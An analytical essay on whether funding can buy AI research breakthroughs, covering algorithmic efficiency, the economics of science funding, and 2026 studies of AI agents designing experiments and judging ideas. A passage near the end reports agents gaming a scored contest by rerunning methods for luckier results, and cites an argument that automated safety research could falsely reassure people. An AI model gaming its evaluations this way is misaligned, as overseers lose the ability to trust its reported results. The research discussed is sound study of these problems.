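But both big ideas help a lab with a large budget much more than a lab with a small one. For a very small training run, of about 10^16 calculations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues expect from a decade of better hardware. The gain reaches the thousands only at about 10^22 calculations, which the study takes as the typical budget for notable models in 2023.

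Money can therefore keep increasing the value of an old idea. The efficiency of frontier models relative to an LSTM appears to grow by about 63% a year simply because developers train them with more compute, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. Measured progress in algorithms can thus be rapid even in years when nobody has a new idea.

Compute also affects which ideas people discover. Suppose a new method needs 25% more compute than the old one in a small test, but its efficiency relative to the old one doubles with every thousandfold increase in scale. A researcher who runs only small tests would reject it, but at a thousand times the scale it would save more than a third of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods may exist, though they haven't found one.

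This helps to reconcile Sutskever's view with Patel's. It took little compute to come up with the Transformer but a lot to know that it deserved billions of dollars.

The study by Gundlach and colleagues covers pretraining efficiency only up to 2023. It leaves out reasoning models, which by another estimate they cite are equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. It also includes no experiments on better data. If reasoning and data account for much of the progress since 2023, that progress may look less concentrated.

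### What more money bought in other sciences

Other fields have tried for decades to buy more ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared growth in research effort with growth in results. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so paying the same people more doesn't count as extra effort.

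The density of computer chips doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, as Moore's law predicted. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine.

The money still bought progress. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density. The ratio for AI seems to be lower. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but warns that such results rest on limited data and simplified models. Even so, a ratio above 1 means that growing investment can buy rapid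 progress even as ideas become harder to find. If research effort stops growing, however, progress is unlikely to continue at the same rate.

When research funding rises suddenly, some of it goes into higher pay for existing scientists, because the supply of trained scientists can't grow quickly. Meta's offers are an extreme example. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that increases in US government research spending significantly raised the incomes of scientists and engineers. He calculated that estimates which ignored this overstated the effect of research spending by 30–50%.

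An extra grant can also add little to a researcher's output. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared applicants just above and below the cut-off for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase. Many unsuccessful applicants probably found money elsewhere. An AI researcher who turns down one rich lab can usually find money elsewhere too.

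How a funder supports people seems to make more difference. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, adjusting for differences in their earlier records. HHMI chooses people instead of projects, funds them for at least five years and tolerates early failure. A typical NIH grant is shorter and pays for a defined project.

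The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They were also 35% more likely to publish papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. That makes it less likely that HHMI had just picked better scientists, since better scientists shouldn't have more failures. The funding seems to have let the investigators take bigger risks.

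But HHMI also provided more money, and the match between the groups can't have been perfect. The study is therefore good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but weaker evidence that patience alone explains the results. An AI researcher on a large package gets plenty of money and compute, but may also face a performance target and a product launch within a year. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's results suggest that such a job is badly designed for producing breakthroughs, even if it pays well.

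More researchers can make it harder for new ideas to get noticed. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The most cited 0.1% of papers in electrical engineering received 1.5% of the citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it produced 100,000. The most cited papers also kept their rankings for longer in large fields.

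Chu and Evans think that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known work, and that new papers have trouble getting enough attention to challenge it. But fields usually grow as they age, so some of the effect may come from maturity instead of size. Citation counts also don't measure progress directly. A frontier lab can test an obscure idea before it becomes popular, if somebody there notices it. Still, Sutskever describes an industry in which everyone scales the same recipe, which is close to what Chu and Evans would predict for a field that has grown very fast.

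### Which premises survive

According to the argument from scarce insight, transformative AI needs further conceptual advances, which come from rare human insight that money can't produce on demand.

AI plausibly needs further advances, but this is unproven. Two ideas produced most of the measured gains up to 2023, so it would be surprising if no others mattered. But labs have kept improving their systems quickly while working mostly within the Transformer design. Sutskever and LeCun could be right about what current systems lack, and those systems could still transform the economy before anyone adds it.

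Labs have more ideas than they can test, so steady improvement depends little on rare insight. Such insight matters more in choosing which idea deserves a very large experiment, because small tests can mislead and large ones are expensive. Whether people must make that choice depends on how good AI systems become at research.

The claim about money is true if it means that nobody can order a particular breakthrough by a particular date. It is false if it means that funding has no effect on how long the field has to wait. In the earlier illustration with six years of waiting for ideas and four of building, no budget could reduce the total below six years. If money makes ideas arrive m times as fast and building k times as fast, the total is instead

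6/m + 4/k

If research labour increases tenfold while compute stays fixed, m is 1.8 and the wait for ideas falls from six years to 3.3, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and no duplication of effort. If labour and compute both increase tenfold, and progress rises with the square root of effort, m is 3.2 and the wait falls to 1.9 years. If the missing idea depends on one or two people whom nobody can identify in advance, m stays close to 1.

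Money can raise m by paying for more independent attempts. If each of 50 research programmes has a 2% chance of finding an important idea, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

But if the 50 programmes are ten copies each of five approaches, and the copies succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%. A funder who wants a breakthrough should therefore care a lot about whether its projects differ from everyone else's. SSI and AMI Labs are valuable to the field for this reason, even if each will probably fail.

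Another option is to give less famous researchers long-term support. An HHMI investigator now receives about $11 million over seven years, so a $300 million package for one AI researcher would pay for about 27 such appointments. AI experiments can cost much more than biology experiments. A lab trying to catch up by next year would also be right to hire the star. But 27 people with the freedom to fail would probably give the field a better chance than one star of finding an idea that nobody is looking for.

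Training more researchers could help for longer, and high pay may attract able students who would otherwise have gone into finance or physics. But training is also the slowest way to spend the money, because a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will typically finish in 2031 or 2032, after the date by which Patel expects superintelligence.

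## Whether AI systems can supply the insight

Training a new researcher takes five or six years, but a lab can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. If models could come up with good research ideas and pick the best ones, a lab could get more insight by buying more compute, and the scarcity of star researchers would matter much less. Studies from the second half of 2026 suggest this is already partly true. Models did very well when they could quickly check whether an idea worked, and much worse when they had to judge an idea before anyone had tried it.

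### Designing experiments

The best evidence that AI has research taste comes from *TasteVal*, in which Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the 24 experts they had recruited. Each model tried each of the eight problems six times under the same conditions as the experts, except that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused one problem. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the best expert attempt needed, divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This comparison disadvantages the models, because it sets a model's average run against the best human attempt on each problem. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a lab could run it about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt.

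The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If it kept doubling at that rate for another year, it would reach about 37. Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But this assumes that models get better at choosing problems as fast as they get better at designing experiments, and TasteVal doesn't measure how well they choose problems.

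The quality of the models' final solutions has risen more slowly. Their scores relative to the expert's, not adjusted for compute, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models are rapidly getting faster at matching an expert, but they are improving more slowly beyond that level.

The solutions weren't very original either. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to compare 540 final submissions with the existing literature, and it found no new component in them or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts hadn't invented anything new, so this is no evidence that people are more original. It does mean the 2.3 measures skill with known methods, which is mainly useful for steady improvement.

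### Improving training methods

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents a more open-ended job in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to find training methods that would make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with them when they are wrong.

Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring on public tests. It could see the other agents' results before trying again. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen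 and on a larger model.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for that long would cost roughly $130, not counting the chips for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

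Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each behaviour and kept the best. If 150 equally good methods get noisy scores, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard deviations too high by luck alone. The agents' methods did work on the unseen tests, but those tests compared them with the untrained model, not with the human ideas.

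The study's test of human ideas matters more for the value of stars. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of searches did about equally well. However, the agents could abandon a human idea after a fair trial, and the ideas came from experienced researchers rather than the most famous in the field.

The agents' own ideas were conventional. When they tried to stop a model from agreeing with mistaken users, 98% of their methods followed one published approach. Chen and colleagues then added an AI judge that rejected proposals that weren't novel enough. This raised the winning methods' novelty ratings above those of the human ideas. In a broader test of behaviour, however, the novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other. A lab can apparently get unusual ideas from a model just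 by rejecting conventional ones, but it still has to test which ones work.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had a similar result. Nine agents closed 97% of the gap between a weakly trained model and one trained on correct answers. They worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

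Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to a frontier lab's real work. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version Sonnet produced scored 65% on a test of good behaviour. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

### How much research Claude leads

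Experiments like these don't show how much of a lab's research AI does. Anthropic estimated this for its own work in September 2026, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

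By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise is probably real, because the change is so large, but the exact level is less reliable. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and a model might overestimate what models contribute. A person still gives the high-level instruction, which may contain the most important idea. For example, Claude could lead every task in a project that a human researcher chose.

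Even if Claude's 26% of the work took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before, the lab would work only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier pace. Much of the extra speed may come from Claude collaborating on a larger share of the work. Globaia, summarising METR's findings, reports that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life" in that area.

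Output can also grow faster than insight. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code is as good as before, this should have at least doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. One reader of Kwa's note replied that coding agents let people test more product ideas at lower cost, but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

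### Judging ideas in advance

The strongest evidence against AI systems having research taste comes from *TASTE*, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton at Anthropic of whether models can recognise the better of two AI safety proposals. On a set of 92 pairs drawn from proposals written by a Claude model, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

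With 92 pairs, the standard error of that 60% is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 5 percentage points

so the result is clearly below the human figure but barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 also needed its highest effort setting to reach 60%. At its lowest, it scored 48%, no better than guessing.

The low scores may mean that models are bad judges of research, or that the labels reflect the preferences of a particular group of researchers. Before the experts discussed the proposals, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, and the models had no such discussion. Nobody carried out the projects, so a model that disagreed with the experts could sometimes have been right.

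TasteVal includes a test that avoids this problem. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments they had already run, gave models a description of each one and the results of earlier ones, and asked them to predict its score. The simplest prediction is that each score will equal the last one, and even a perfect forecaster would make some errors because training is noisy. The best models had closed about half the gap between that simple prediction and a perfect forecaster. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of it until late 2030. Their foresight therefore seems to be improving much more slowly than their skill at learning from experiments.

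Models do better at judging smaller decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. People are most likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so Claude's advantage would probably be smaller over a whole project. But much of research consists of such choices, and models are improving quickly on this measure.

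### Original results in mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that AI can have deep and original ideas. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a neural network. Multiplying two very large n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and the proof showed that the smallest possible ω is exactly 9/4.

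The school method has ω = 3, and decades of human work had reduced it to about 2.37. For n = 10,000, going from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps by a further factor of

10,000^0.12 ≈ 3

ignoring fixed overheads, which in methods of this kind are often so large that the method is useless in practice. The result is a good test of insight because many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. A system that only followed expert opinion would have looked for a proof of the wrong answer. Outside researchers have since proved the faster method for themselves.

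AI has also solved a Millennium Prize problem, which Patel says took 88 hours. These results make it hard to argue that deep insight must come from humans.

However, people had chosen both problems long before AI solved them. The proofs show that AI can solve a famous problem, but they don't show that it can recognise which new questions are worth asking. Nobody had given the Transformer's inventors a precise statement to prove, so they had to work out part of the question as well as the answer.

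### When checking is expensive

A mathematician with a proof checker can make thousands of wrong attempts, because checking each one takes very little time or money and a correct proof is certain to pass. An AI lab may have to spend millions of dollars to learn whether a training method works at scale. If one idea in 100 works and a full test costs $5 million, a lab that picks ideas at random will spend an average of $500 million per success.

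Suppose a judge compares two ideas at a time and the lab tests the one the judge prefers. The cost depends on how often the judge prefers the good idea when only one is good.

| Judge's accuracy | Share of tested ideas that work | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.0% | $500 million |
| 60% | 1.2% | $417 million |
| 77% | 1.5% | $326 million |

The accuracies are the TASTE scores of the best model and the average expert, on the simplifying assumption that agreeing with experts is the same as being right. Under these assumptions, the human judge saves the lab about $90 million per success compared with the model, so a few good decisions a year could pay for a very expensive researcher.

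Small experiments can narrow the gap, because an agent that runs a hundred of them needs less foresight than a person who can run five. TasteVal suggests that models are already very good at such experiments. But a small experiment can lead to rejecting an idea that works only at scale.

Many research goals also lack a clear score, even at small scale. Jaffe and Sherburn simulated this on four of their problems by hiding the scoring method from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts whose results set the baseline had known the scoring method. But the drop is what one would expect if models rely heavily on feedback. Without the scoring method, the models built their own tests in most runs, as a human researcher would.

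An unclear goal can also make bad research look good. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Even with a clear score, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a luckier result. None of those attempts became a winning method. Such cheating would be harder to catch with a vaguer goal.

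The results carry over best to work that a lab can score quickly, such as improving training efficiency on small models or finding better data, and worst to a decision to abandon the current approach and spend a billion dollars on an untested one.

### What happens to the value of a star

Automation could make the best researchers more valuable. If agents do most of the work, each decision about what they should work on affects more of it, in the same way that a larger compute budget makes a better decision worth more. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while humans still set the direction. A bad choice by one of those people would waste the work of a hundred. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called taste "a new core skill", according to *Can Machines Learn Taste?*

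The opposite argument is that AI will also take over directing research. A star can pay attention to only a few projects, but a lab can assign a copy of a model to every project. Rival labs may be able to rent a similar model, so good judgement would stop being scarce. The finding that agents did equally well without a human idea to start from supports this view, at least for problems with a clear score.

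Both arguments fit into one formula. If B is the research spending that a star directs, and e is how much more productive the star makes it than the best available alternative would, then

value of the star = B × e

Automation increases B, because one person can direct more work, but it also reduces e, because the best alternative to the star may now be a model. Suppose a star directs $1 billion of research a year and makes it 5% more productive, which is worth $50 million. If agents let the star direct $10 billion and the advantage shrinks to 2%, the value rises to $200 million. If the advantage shrinks to 0.2%, the value falls to $20 million. Once the model chooses better than the star, this part of the star's value disappears.

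A researcher's value could therefore rise for several years and then fall suddenly. Designing experiments, where models already match or beat experts, will probably be the first skill to lose its value. Choosing problems and deciding how to measure success should keep their value for longer. Chen and colleagues expect a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results.

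Recent hiring suggests that labs still want stars. Anthropic recruited Andrej Karpathy and John Jumper in May and June 2026, while the share of its research that Claude led was rising from under 1% to 26%, a trend Anthropic knew more about than any outsider. OpenAI recruited Noam Shazeer in June. It also reportedly hired Lilian Weng to lead research on AI systems that improve themselves, which may be the most telling case because her job was to be directing automation.

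Demand for less famous researchers hasn't collapsed either. Ordinary model researchers in China expected twice as much pay in 2026 as in 2025. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising. Labs also pay doctoral interns several hundred dollars a day, which they would have little reason to do if agents were already replacing most researchers.

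This evidence fits the view that automation raises the value of people, but it doesn't prove it. Compute budgets were also growing, which would have raised pay even without automation. Labs also hire stars for their reputation and their knowledge of rivals' methods, and neither depends on having better taste than a model. Pay may also lag, because a lab that isn't sure when models will overtake its best people has good reason to keep them until it is sure.
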